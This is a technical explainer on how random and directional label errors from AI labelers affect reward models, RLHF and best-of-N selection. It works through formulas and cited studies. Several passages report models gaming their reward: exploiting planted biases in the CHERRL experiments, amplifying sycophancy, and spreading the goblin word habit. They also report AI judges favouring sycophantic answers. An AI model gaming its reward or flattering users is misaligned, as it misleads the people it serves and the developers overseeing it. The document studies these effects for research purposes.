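Using two wordings and two orders brings the total to 784 comparisons. The standard deviation is a guess, but a small pilot could measure it. The result would apply only to "harm" and "hurt". A labeler might favor responses that repeat "privacy" but not those that repeat "harm", so the researchers would need to test many principles before drawing conclusions about a whole constitution.

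## How much random label error can a reward model absorb?

A reward model can learn from labels with many random errors, as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. If rewording a principle flips about 5% of an AI labeler's choices at random, the reward margins shrink slightly, and the developer needs somewhat more data to reach the same precision. Experiments with much higher error rates mostly support this, but they also show that noise can push a reward model toward longer responses and that errors on close pairs can be especially harmful.

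### How random flips shrink a margin

Suppose a developer has many pairs like the one about Anna's messages, in which one response declines to help with spying and the other explains how to do it. The labeler prefers the refusal in a share p of these pairs. A rewording then flips a share e of the labels at random. A refusal can now win a label in two ways. Either the labeler preferred it and the label stayed the same, or the labeler preferred the other response and the label flipped. The new share of labels that favor refusals is:

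p′ = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

If 80% of labels favor refusal (p = 0.80) and 5% of all labels are flipped at random (e = 0.05), the share favoring refusal falls to 77%. The log-odds and the reward margin that best fits the labels both fall from 1.39 to 1.21, so the reward model still scores refusals higher, but by less.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives a simpler form:

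p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

Flipping each label at random with probability e multiplies a pair's distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. This factor is positive when e is below 0.5, so the response that most labels favored stays ahead. At e = 0.5, every pair splits evenly and the labels contain no information.

| Share that favored the refusal | Log-odds with no flips | With 5% flips | With 30% flips |
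|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.77 | 0.83 |

Random flips shrink large margins the most. If 5% of labels are flipped, even a response that every labeler prefers gets only 95% of the labels, so the log-odds can't exceed 2.94.

Smaller margins between scores don't change which response best-of-N selection picks, because that depends only on their order. In reinforcement learning, halving every margin would have the same effect as doubling the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a developer could offset it by lowering that weight. But random label flips don't shrink all margins equally, so the reward model would still understate how much worse a dangerous response is than a merely unhelpful one.

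Soft labels can shrink in the same way even if no choice flips. Suppose every label in a group of similar pairs is 0.80, and a rewording adds 1 to the log-odds on half of them and subtracts 1 on the other half. The new labels are 0.92 and 0.60, so the labeler still prefers the same response in every pair. But the average label falls to 0.76, and a reward model that can't distinguish the two halves will fit a margin of about 1.13 instead of 1.39.

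### How much extra data the flips cost

Random flips also make each label less informative. The typical random error in a preference estimated from n labels is proportional to 1/√n. If flips multiply the preference by 1 − 2e, the random error must be multiplied by the same factor for the preference to stand out as clearly as before, which takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for training a chatbot on preference labels. The result compares worst-case guarantees for simplified models, so it is only a rough guide to real training.

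| Flip rate | Remaining distance from an even split | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 91% | 1.2 times |
| 13% | 74% | 1.8 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |

The first two rows correspond to the average excess flip rate in JudgeSense and the rate for its most sensitive judge on choices between responses. Pairs with a clear favorite need somewhat more extra labels, because their labels varied little before the flips added variation. For example, if 80% of labels favor one response before any flips, a 5% flip rate means that estimating that share with the same precision takes 1.37 times as many labels, compared with 1.23 times for an even split.

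If 4.5% of the labels were randomly flipped, Bai and colleagues' 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons would be worth about 151,000 clean ones. A developer who can cheaply produce more AI labels could make up the difference.

Even this estimate may be too high, because it counts every flip as a new error. The labels under the original wording contain random errors too. If each wording independently produces a random error in 2.3% of pairs, the two sets of labels will disagree on about 4.5% of pairs (2 × 0.023 × 0.977). Switching to the paraphrase then replaces one set of errors with another and adds no noise overall.

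### Correcting for a known flip rate

If a developer knows the flip rate, they can adjust the training formula to compensate. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss. For one comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner. Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as recorded) − e × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

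Suppose the reward model gives Response A a probability of 0.70 and the true label favors A. The ordinary loss is 0.357 for the correct label and 1.204 for a flipped one. If 10% of labels are flipped at random (e = 0.1), the corrected losses are 0.251 and 1.310. The average corrected loss is then 0.9 × 0.251 + 0.1 × 1.310 = 0.357, the same as the ordinary loss on clean labels. The errors no longer shrink the margin on average, but they still make individual labels less reliable, so the developer needs more data.

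Chowdhury and colleagues designed the correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. They call the corrected version robust DPO and show that the same formula works for reward models.

The researchers tested both versions on a simple task in which GPT-2 large, a small language model from 2019, continued the openings of film reviews and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the results were. They flipped 40% of the training preferences at random.

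| Training method | Clean labels | 40% flipped, no correction | 40% flipped, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The researchers also tried label smoothing, a common alternative that trains the model on labels such as 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. With 40% of labels flipped, smoothing lowered the DPO score to 0.83 but raised the reinforcement learning score to 0.87. The corrected loss did better in both cases.

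These results are close to a best case for the correction. The task depended on one easily recognized quality, and the researchers removed pairs whose two reviews were almost equally positive. They also created the label errors themselves, so the errors fit the correction's main assumption that every pair has the same chance of being flipped, whatever the responses contain.

Real errors often break that assumption. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried conventional noise-correction methods on human preference labels and judged them poorly suited because they typically ignore differences between examples. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped selected labels so that shorter responses won more often, then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters. With at least 20% of labels flipped, a method that explicitly modeled noise became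 less accurate than ordinary DPO. This shows that correcting for the wrong kind of error can be worse than not correcting at all, though the method tested wasn't robust DPO.

A developer could estimate e by labeling a sample under two wordings, but the estimate helps only if the flips are random. The correction strengthens every preference in the labels, including any that the wording introduced. If a rewording raised the share of labels that favor higher-echo responses from 50% to 53%, a correction for 5% random flips would raise the fitted share to about 53.3%.

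### Accuracy falls more slowly than confidence

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) was an early test of random flips on real preference data. The researchers used four public datasets and four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and flipped labels at increasing rates. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. The paper concludes that performance is largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped.

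These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, since guessing already gives an accuracy of 50%. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70% and it keeps 90% of that, it scores 63%, so it has lost 7 of its 20 points above chance.

Shen and colleagues also found that the probabilities behind the reward model's choices shrank toward 0.5 as the flip rate rose, as the formula predicts. For one dataset, this made the probabilities more accurate, with the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results falling from 0.183 with no added flips to 0.086 with 30%. The reward model had been overconfident, so smaller margins fit the test data better.

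In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) saw a similarly gradual decline when they replaced preference ratings with random ones. Replacing a quarter of the ratings lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 80.4%.

Wu (2026) measured the margins directly in *Aligning to Illusions*, using Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations (160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs). Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs. Wu then trained two language models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), several times each from different random starting points.

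The average reward margin halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The formula predicts that small margins halve at 25% and large ones earlier, so DeBERTa's result fits. Gemma's margins shrank more slowly than predicted, possibly because one pass through the training data wasn't enough for them to match the labels fully. Both figures are estimates from a curve through only five swap rates. The difference between the models may come from their size or their design, since they differ in both.

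Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the human labels were already wrong before Wu swapped any, based on how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the hired workers. Including those errors, DeBERTa's margin halved when about 23% to 26% of all labels were wrong.

Accuracy changed much less than the margins:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
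| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell only slightly, but many individual rankings changed. The reward model ranked 11.3% of test pairs, or about 970, differently from the clean model. Accuracy fell by the equivalent of about 77 pairs, so roughly 520 rankings went from right to wrong and 450 from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs. But a developer who checked only accuracy would probably conclude that the swapped labels had made no difference.

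Comparing two reward models pair by pair is more sensitive. A standard test of whether two models make different errors detected the 10% swap in 64% of Wu's comparisons and the 20% swap in all of them. A developer could use the same test on two reward models trained under different wordings of a principle. Comparing models trained on repeated runs of the same wording would also help, by showing how many rankings change even when the wording doesn't.

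### Selecting responses with a noisy reward model

To see how label noise affects a chatbot's responses, Wu generated 64 candidates for each of 200 prompts and used the reward models for best-of-N selection. The clean reward model then scored the winners. With clean labels, selection raised the average score by 0.335 over a random choice. The gain shrank as the swap rate rose and was nearly zero at 50%.

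The result at 50% follows from the formula, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. It doesn't show that selection fails at the flip rates found for paraphrases. The comparison also favors models that resemble the clean reward model, because that model is both a competitor and the judge. With an independent judge, the gain from clean labels and the loss from noise might both be smaller.

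Wu points out that even the reward model trained with 50% swaps gave its chosen responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This would happen with any scores, since the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of eight, so rising reward scores don't show that the responses are getting better.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested whether more data still helps when the labels are noisy. A 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges, and its scores counted as the true quality of each response. Smaller reward models learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and then selected the best of up to 8,192 responses.

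In the noisy version, the researchers drew each label at random, using probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, a response whose true score is 3 points below the other's is still labeled better about 5% of the time, and that chance rises toward 50% as the scores get closer. Overall, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noise-free ones.

The best improvement in true quality kept growing with the amount of data, roughly following the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This curve explained 95% to 96% of the variation in the results with noisy labels, compared with about 99% for the same models with clean ones. The researchers suggest that larger datasets may be needed before the noise fully averages out. A good fit shows that gains continued in the same pattern, but not how much the noise reduced quality.

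Given this pattern, a modest loss of data probably matters little in a large dataset. If gains were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 182,831 comparisons to the equivalent of 151,000 would reduce them by less than 1%. This estimate is rough because it combines the data loss from one study with the growth curve from another.

### Random errors can increase a preference for length

Noise weakens some of what a reward model learns more than the rest. Wu found that the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with clean labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% swapped, and 0.29 with 30% swapped. Longer responses scored relatively higher as the labels became noisier, although the swaps had nothing to do with length.

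One possible reason is that length is easier to learn than quality. Suppose Response A gives accurate advice about removing a wasp nest, and Response B gives longer advice with an error. To prefer A, the reward model may need many consistent examples to learn to recognize the error, but it can learn to detect length from far fewer. Label noise makes the examples less consistent, so it may impair the model's ability to detect errors before its ability to detect length.

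That explanation can't account for the result at 50%. The labels then contained no information about length or anything else, yet the order of the scores still had a 0.39 correlation with length. This tendency must come from the language model or the training process. The scores had also moved close together, so length made little difference to their values. But best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so it would still tend to pick longer responses.

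A random shift in the labels can therefore lead to a systematic preference in the reward model, which sorting the flips by feature may not reveal. For example, a rewording might flip labels equally often toward longer and shorter responses, but the reward model could still come to favor length slightly more. To check, a developer would have to measure the correlation between length and score in the finished reward model.

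The effect is probably small at the flip rates found for paraphrases. A correlation of 0.16 means that length accounts for about 2.6% of the variation in scores, and a correlation of 0.22 raises this to about 4.8%. Wu didn't test swap rates between 0% and 10%, where the average for paraphrases falls. A paraphrase that only replaces old random errors with new ones, without adding noise overall, might not cause any increase.

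### Errors on close pairs

The flip rate alone doesn't determine how much damage errors do. In another experiment, Wu swapped 30% of the labels but chose them by reward margin. One version swapped the labels of the pairs with the largest margins, in which the preferred response was clearly better, and the other swapped those of the pairs with the smallest margins, in which the two responses were close.

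Swapping the close pairs did far more harm than swapping the clear ones. It made DeBERTa rank 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model, almost as many as the 44% with random swaps at 50%. Swapping the clear pairs changed 23% of the rankings. Gemma's results followed the same pattern.

This matters for paraphrases because Yagubyan's near-ties suggest that rewording a principle flips close choices more easily than clear ones. If most of these flips fall on close pairs, a 5% flip rate might do more harm than swapping 5% of labels at random.

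But Wu reversed every close pair, so the flip rate within that group was 100%. At that rate, the formula gives p′ = 1 − p, which reverses every preference. The reward model received thousands of labels that consistently favored the wrong response.

A random rewording effect is much milder. Suppose the rewording flips 4.5% of all labels, all of them among the closest 30% of pairs. The flip rate within that group is then 15%, and small margins keep 70% of their size. If the excess flip rate across all labels were 13%, the rate within the group would be about 43%. The close pairs would then provide almost no training signal, but most of their labels would still favor the original choice. Real flips are probably less concentrated, since Weng and colleagues found nearly as many excess flips on clear records as on ambiguous ones.

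Independent random pushes also can't reverse a whole group of close pairs. Each push is about as likely to favor the original choice as to oppose it, so at most about half of the choices will flip, and the share gets that high only when the two responses in each pair are practically tied.

Aouad and colleagues used noise that better models a random rewording effect. It also fell mostly on close pairs, but no label had more than a 50% chance of being wrong. It changed a slightly larger share of labels than Wu's targeted swaps, yet the reward models kept improving with more data. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also treats noise that falls mainly on close cases as more realistic than uniform noise, and reports that its training method is robust to it. But the flipped labels recorded which of two pairs showed the stronger preference, so the result may not apply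 to ordinary preference labels.

It is also unclear why swapping close pairs did so much more harm than swapping clear ones. In the standard training formula, a reversed label on a clear pair changes the scores more than one on a close pair, because it contradicts the reward model more strongly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset that Wu later used and sorted the pairs by average margin. Reward models trained only on pairs with margins near zero were right about half the time, no better than guessing. If those labels contain so little information, reversing them should do limited damage. The two studies may have sorted the pairs differently, and Wu doesn't specify which model's margins defined the groups.

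To check how a rewording affects close pairs, a developer can group them by the labeler's original probability and calculate the flip rate in each group. If the rate is near 50% among the closest pairs, their labels depend almost entirely on the wording, so the developer could drop them or use soft labels near 0.5. A rate well above 50% in a large group would mean that the rewording is moving those choices in a consistent direction, because independent random shifts wouldn't produce it.

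## What happens when label errors share a direction?

More data doesn't correct label errors that share a direction. The reward model learns the labeler's bias as if it were part of response quality, and extra labels only make it learn the bias more precisely. Reinforcement learning can then turn a slight bias into a common behavior. The evidence for this comes from biases with causes other than paraphrasing, including some that researchers introduced deliberately.

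### Why extra labels don't remove a lean

Suppose an AI labeler compares many pairs of equally good responses, and one response in each pair repeats the word "harm" from the principle. It is an open question whether labelers really favor such echoes, but suppose this one picks the echoing response 55% of the time. The reward margin that fits those labels is:

ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

The reward model therefore gives a bonus of 0.20 to responses with the word. It receives only the responses and their labels, so it can't distinguish the lean from a real difference in quality. Soft labels that average 0.55 produce the same bonus.

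The table shows where the measured share and the bonus would fall 95% of the time.

| Labeled pairs | Share won by the echoing response | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% to 65% | −0.19 to 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 54% to 56% | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 54.9% to 55.1% | 0.197 to 0.205 |

With 100 pairs, chance could hide or even reverse the lean, but with a million, the reward model learns a bonus of almost exactly 0.20. If the errors were only random, the bonus would approach zero as the number of pairs grew.

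Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can represent any set of scores, so there is no sampling error. If the Bradley-Terry formula correctly describes the labelers' choices, agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting responses whenever the average log-odds favor them. If the formula is only approximately correct, this still happens as long as the log-odds favor agreeing responses by a large enough margin relative to the error in the fit.

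The argument holds whatever causes the errors to share a direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to changes in the state of human raters, and rewording a principle could have the same effect on an AI labeler.

A reward model can also be more consistent in its bias than the labeler. When two responses are equally good, the labeler picks the echoing one 55 times in 100. The reward model always adds 0.20 to the echoing response's score, so it ranks that response first every time. Most real pairs differ in other ways, and those differences often outweigh 0.20, but the bonus can still change the ranking of close pairs.

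### How training amplifies a small bonus

Let β be the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best possible chatbot then gives each response this probability:

trained probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to one. A bonus of 0.20 therefore multiplies the odds of an echoing response by exp(0.20 / β). At β = 0.1, that is exp(2), or about 7.4.

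Suppose 10% of the chatbot's responses contain the word before training. The odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11. Multiplying by 7.4 gives 0.82, so 45% of responses contain the word after training, even though the labeler picked the echoing response only slightly more than half the time.

The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
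| 0.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |

(Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight, so in their formulas a larger β means stronger training.)

A smaller lean also has an effect. In the earlier example, where flips split 80/20, the higher-echo response's share of wins rose from 50% to 53%. If the two responses are otherwise equally good, the bonus is 0.12, and at β = 0.1 the habit rises from 10% to 27%.

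These figures depend on responses with and without the word having the same spread of rewards apart from the bonus. They also depend on the scores keeping the scale that the Bradley-Terry formula gives them, because rescaling the scores is equivalent to changing β. Most importantly, they depend on training reaching the optimum. At β = 0.001, the weight in the recipe that Bai and colleagues reused, the formula predicts the habit in practically every response. But real training may stop long before that point, and Shapira and colleagues note that limits on computing power and on the chatbot itself can change the outcome.

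Best-of-N selection increases the habit much less than full optimization does. Suppose the scores of a chatbot's responses, apart from the bonus, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer keeps the best of 64 responses, the share with the habit rises from 10% to about 15%, and the average score rises by about 2.3. Full optimization at β = 0.1 would raise the share to 45%, but it would also raise the average score by about 10, which is an extreme increase. A developer who stops optimizing earlier will see a smaller change in the habit.

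The effect also depends on how common the habit was before training. At β = 0.1, a habit found in 0.1% of responses rises only to 0.7%, while one found in half of them rises to 88%. A habit can therefore stay rare after training even if the reward model favors it.

#### When the average reward is misleading

A response type can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward, because a few very low rewards can outweigh many slightly higher ones. Suppose 19 out of 20 echoing responses each win 55% of their comparisons with ordinary responses, and the other is so flawed that it wins only 1%. Echoing responses then win about 52% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.95 × 0.20 − 0.05 × 4.60 = −0.04, slightly below the ordinary responses' reward of zero.

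Very weak training would make echoes slightly rarer in this case. But at β = 0.1, training nearly eliminates the flawed responses and multiplies the odds of the others by 7.4, so echoes rise from 10% to 44%. Shapira and colleagues show that the effect of strong training depends on the highest-scoring responses of each type. A developer checking for bias should therefore look at those responses as well as the average.

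### Why shifted ratings did little harm

One experiment appears to contradict this argument. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compared two responses on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They corrupted some of the ratings in two ways. "Systematic shift noise" moved a rating by one level, and "random label noise" replaced it with one of the seven levels at random. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known.

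| Ratings changed | Accuracy after shifts | Accuracy after random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Shifting every rating barely changed accuracy, while replacing every rating reduced it to nearly the level of guessing. On a second benchmark, accuracy after shifts stayed between 64.7% and 67.3%, compared with 65.4% for the original ratings.

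But these shifts moved each rating up or down with equal probability, so they had no common direction and canceled out on average. A one-level shift also can't reverse a preference, because a rating of +1 becomes +2 or 0, and −1 becomes −2 or 0.

Even if every rating had moved up one level, the change would have favored whichever response came first. The reward model doesn't see a response's position, so it could have learned a preference from this shift only if the first responses shared some feature, such as greater length. To test the effect of a systematic shift, the researchers could have raised the rating of whichever response contained a list and then checked whether the reward model scored responses with lists higher.

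The random noise was also far milder than reversing the same percentage of ratings would have been, because a replaced rating can land on its original level or another level on the same side of zero. If a rating favored one response, a random replacement favors the other 3 times out of 7. Replacing half of such ratings therefore reverses about 21% of them and turns another 7% into ties.

### Leans in preference data

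Real preference data favors certain features, and reward models trained on it often favor them more strongly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models use as training data. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%.

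If the responses were otherwise equally good, these shares would produce bonuses of 0.18 for jargon and 0.64 for lists. But responses with lists may have been better in other ways, so part of the preference for them could reflect real quality.

To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite responses to add it, then rewrite the results to remove it, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. Three people chose between the two versions in 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models trained on Skywork data.

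The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. For lists, they disagreed on only about 15%, because people usually liked the lists too. Averaged across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

A slight lean toward jargon in the labels could produce this strong preference, because the reward model adds its bonus for jargon every time. The study doesn't prove that this happened, because the researchers didn't train a matching reward model on data without the imbalance, and the Skywork labels came from different people than the test votes.

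#### Do AI labelers avoid the biases of human ones?

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight could avoid inheriting human raters' sycophancy. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found a reason for caution when they also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. On questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", the models chose the more sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

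Those judges are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. The judges also weren't applying a principle against sycophancy. Still, an AI labeler may have a stronger bias than the people it replaces, and a developer would have to measure both to find out.

#### Does the lean predict what selection does?

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's bias predicts a change in behavior. They added a user's mistake to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models.

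On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward model gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. The researchers then used best-of-N selection on new responses, which made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions as N grew and less sycophantic on the others.

This supports the link from reward to behavior, although most questions leaned toward correction. The experiment starts with finished reward models, so it doesn't show where their preference came from. Developers can still learn from it that an overall average may hide opposite leans on different prompts.

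### Planting a bias in the reward

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases and recorded when the model began to exploit them during training. Their setup, CHERRL, uses two AI judges. One scores each response against a rubric, and the other adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a planted feature. Because the researchers kept the two scores separate, they could tell whether a rise in reward came from better responses or from the bonus.

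They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions. For each dataset, they planted four biases in separate runs: specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed three-part format.

The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The researchers counted exploitation as having started once the biased reward exceeded the rubric score by a set amount and the feature was common among the highest-scoring responses.

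| Dataset | Planted bias | Step at which exploitation began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Training without a planted bias raised the score on an instruction-following benchmark from 31.7 to 33.3. Training with any of the three exploited biases left the model worse than before training. On HealthBench, unbiased training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, and the bonus for specific words eliminated about two thirds of that gain.

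A general benchmark might not have revealed the problem. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares responses, the VerInstruct model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, and the one trained without a bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge favored some of the same features.

#### Which biases did the model find first?

The bias toward specific words is the closest to vocabulary echo, and the model began exploiting it fairly early in training on both datasets. The researchers explain the differences in timing by how often a feature appeared in good responses. Using only the first 60 steps, they divided the odds that a successful response had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. On VerInstruct, this ratio was 1.09 for specific words, 0.86 for the three-part format and 0.53 for self-praise, and exploitation began in that order.

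Training reinforces features that accompany good responses. A principle's own words may often be such a feature, so if a labeler did have an echo bias, training might exploit it early. This is only a guess, because the pattern comes from six runs, none of which used words from a principle.

In the two runs without exploitation, the planted features were phrases of blessing on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that the model rarely produced them and might have started exploiting them with more training. This fits the formula, in which a rare behavior grows slowly in absolute terms. A short training run without exploitation therefore doesn't rule out a bias.

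When the researchers repeated representative runs with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the features that accompanied good responses were still the first to be exploited. With the three-part format on VerInstruct, the rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses took about 140 steps at every bonus size, probably because that format was hard for the small model to produce.

CHERRL shows that reinforcement learning can find and exploit a feature that consistently earns a bonus, but the bonus it used was large. It equaled the rubric score of 0.5 that a response had to exceed to count as successful. The researchers also added the bonus directly to the reward, without preference labels or a reward model. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that deliberately biased rubric edits led to biased preference labels and lasting changes in the models trained on them.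 Because those edits were chosen to cause a bias, they don't show what ordinary paraphrasing does.

A developer may be able to catch such a habit during training. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compared early and late responses in the training logs, without access to the separate rubric scores. The agent's best version located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined each training step separately missed three of the six cases.

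### A word habit that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how an unintended reward for particular words led ChatGPT to start mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses to the same task without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

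Creature words also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, where they increased by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI attributes part of this to a feedback loop, in which later models trained on examples that earlier ones had written. Such a loop could work quickly. By the formula, a habit that rises from 10% to 45% in one round of training reaches 86% in a second round that starts from the trained chatbot and uses the same bonus.

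This is a company's account of its own product, with no controlled comparison of training with and without the reward and no test of a reworded principle. But the published part of the Nerdy instructions calls for "playful use of language" and doesn't mention goblins, so a reward can favor words that its instructions don't contain. A developer who tests a paraphrase only for vocabulary echo could miss a habit like this one, so it would also help to check which words became more common in the preferred responses.

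### Correcting a known lean

If the developer knows which feature the labeler favors, they can subtract the bonus from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that keeps training from making a chatbot more sycophantic, which is a fixed penalty on each sycophantic response to a given prompt. The same reasoning applies to the echo example, where the penalty would be:

penalty = β × ln(7.4) = 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.20

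This cancels the bonus exactly, and the habit stays at 10%. For sycophancy, the developer needs a detector that recognizes even implied agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Counting a principle's words is easier, but a penalty on the word "harm" would also apply to responses that need it, such as a warning that a product is harmful to pets. The researchers proved that their correction is the smallest possible but didn't train a model with it.

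The other option is to add labels that lean the opposite way. Bharadwaj and colleagues created extra pairs in which the rejected response always had more of a feature, then trained the reward models further on them. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their overall RewardBench scores stayed about the same. The extra data helped because its labels didn't share the original lean, but most of the disagreement remained even though the researchers knew which five features to target.

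## Does using many paraphrases remove the bias?

Using many paraphrases reduces biases that differ from one wording to the next, because those biases partly cancel out, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the wordings share, such as a preference for a word that appears in every paraphrase. No known study has measured how much of an AI labeler's bias is shared.

### Random drawing in Constitutional AI

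Bai and colleagues drew one of their 16 principles at random for each comparison. They report that the reward model was "notably more robust" than when one principle produced every label, but they call this a qualitative finding and give no figures. "Robust" could mean that the scores were less biased or only that they were steadier.

They did measure how the number of principles affected the earlier training stage, in which the chatbot rewrites its own answers. Adding principles had no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were. They believed that more principles made the answers more varied, but didn't measure this.

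Kundu and colleagues also drew principles at random, from a set of four for each targeted trait and from the nine in the good-for-humanity constitution. Because of the earlier result, they expected this to make the reward model more robust. They suggested that averaging the labeler's answers over all the principles might produce better labels, but left this to future work because it would take much more computation.

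Neither experiment isolates the effect of paraphrasing. Several of the 16 principles are near-paraphrases about harm, but one asks for the more "age-appropriate" response and another for the one that sounds most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. A mixed set could make a reward model more robust by covering more kinds of bad response. To test paraphrasing, researchers would have to compare many wordings of one principle with a single wording.

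### Shared and wording-specific bias

In the earlier formula for a label, b_w was the weight that the labeler gives to some feature of the responses under wording w. If the feature is irrelevant to the principle, this weight is a bias, and it has two parts:

b_w = B + s_w

The shared bias, B, is the same under every wording. The wording-specific bias, s_w, varies and averages zero over all the wordings the developer might have used.

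Suppose the wording-specific biases are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2 log-odds. Their average over 16 wordings then has a standard deviation of 0.2 / √16 = 0.05. A shared bias of 0.2 would still be 0.2 after averaging.

The table applies the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, with a penalty weight of β = 0.1 and a habit that initially appears in 10% of the chatbot's responses. The ranges cover one standard deviation on either side of the average, or about two thirds of cases.

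| Wordings | Shared bias | Total bias | Habit after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 1.5% to 45% |
| 16 | 0 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 6% to 15% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.40 | 10% to 86% |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 33% to 58% |

With no shared bias, using 16 wordings keeps the habit close to its original level. With a shared bias of 0.2, using 16 wordings makes the outcome more predictable, but the habit still becomes several times more common.

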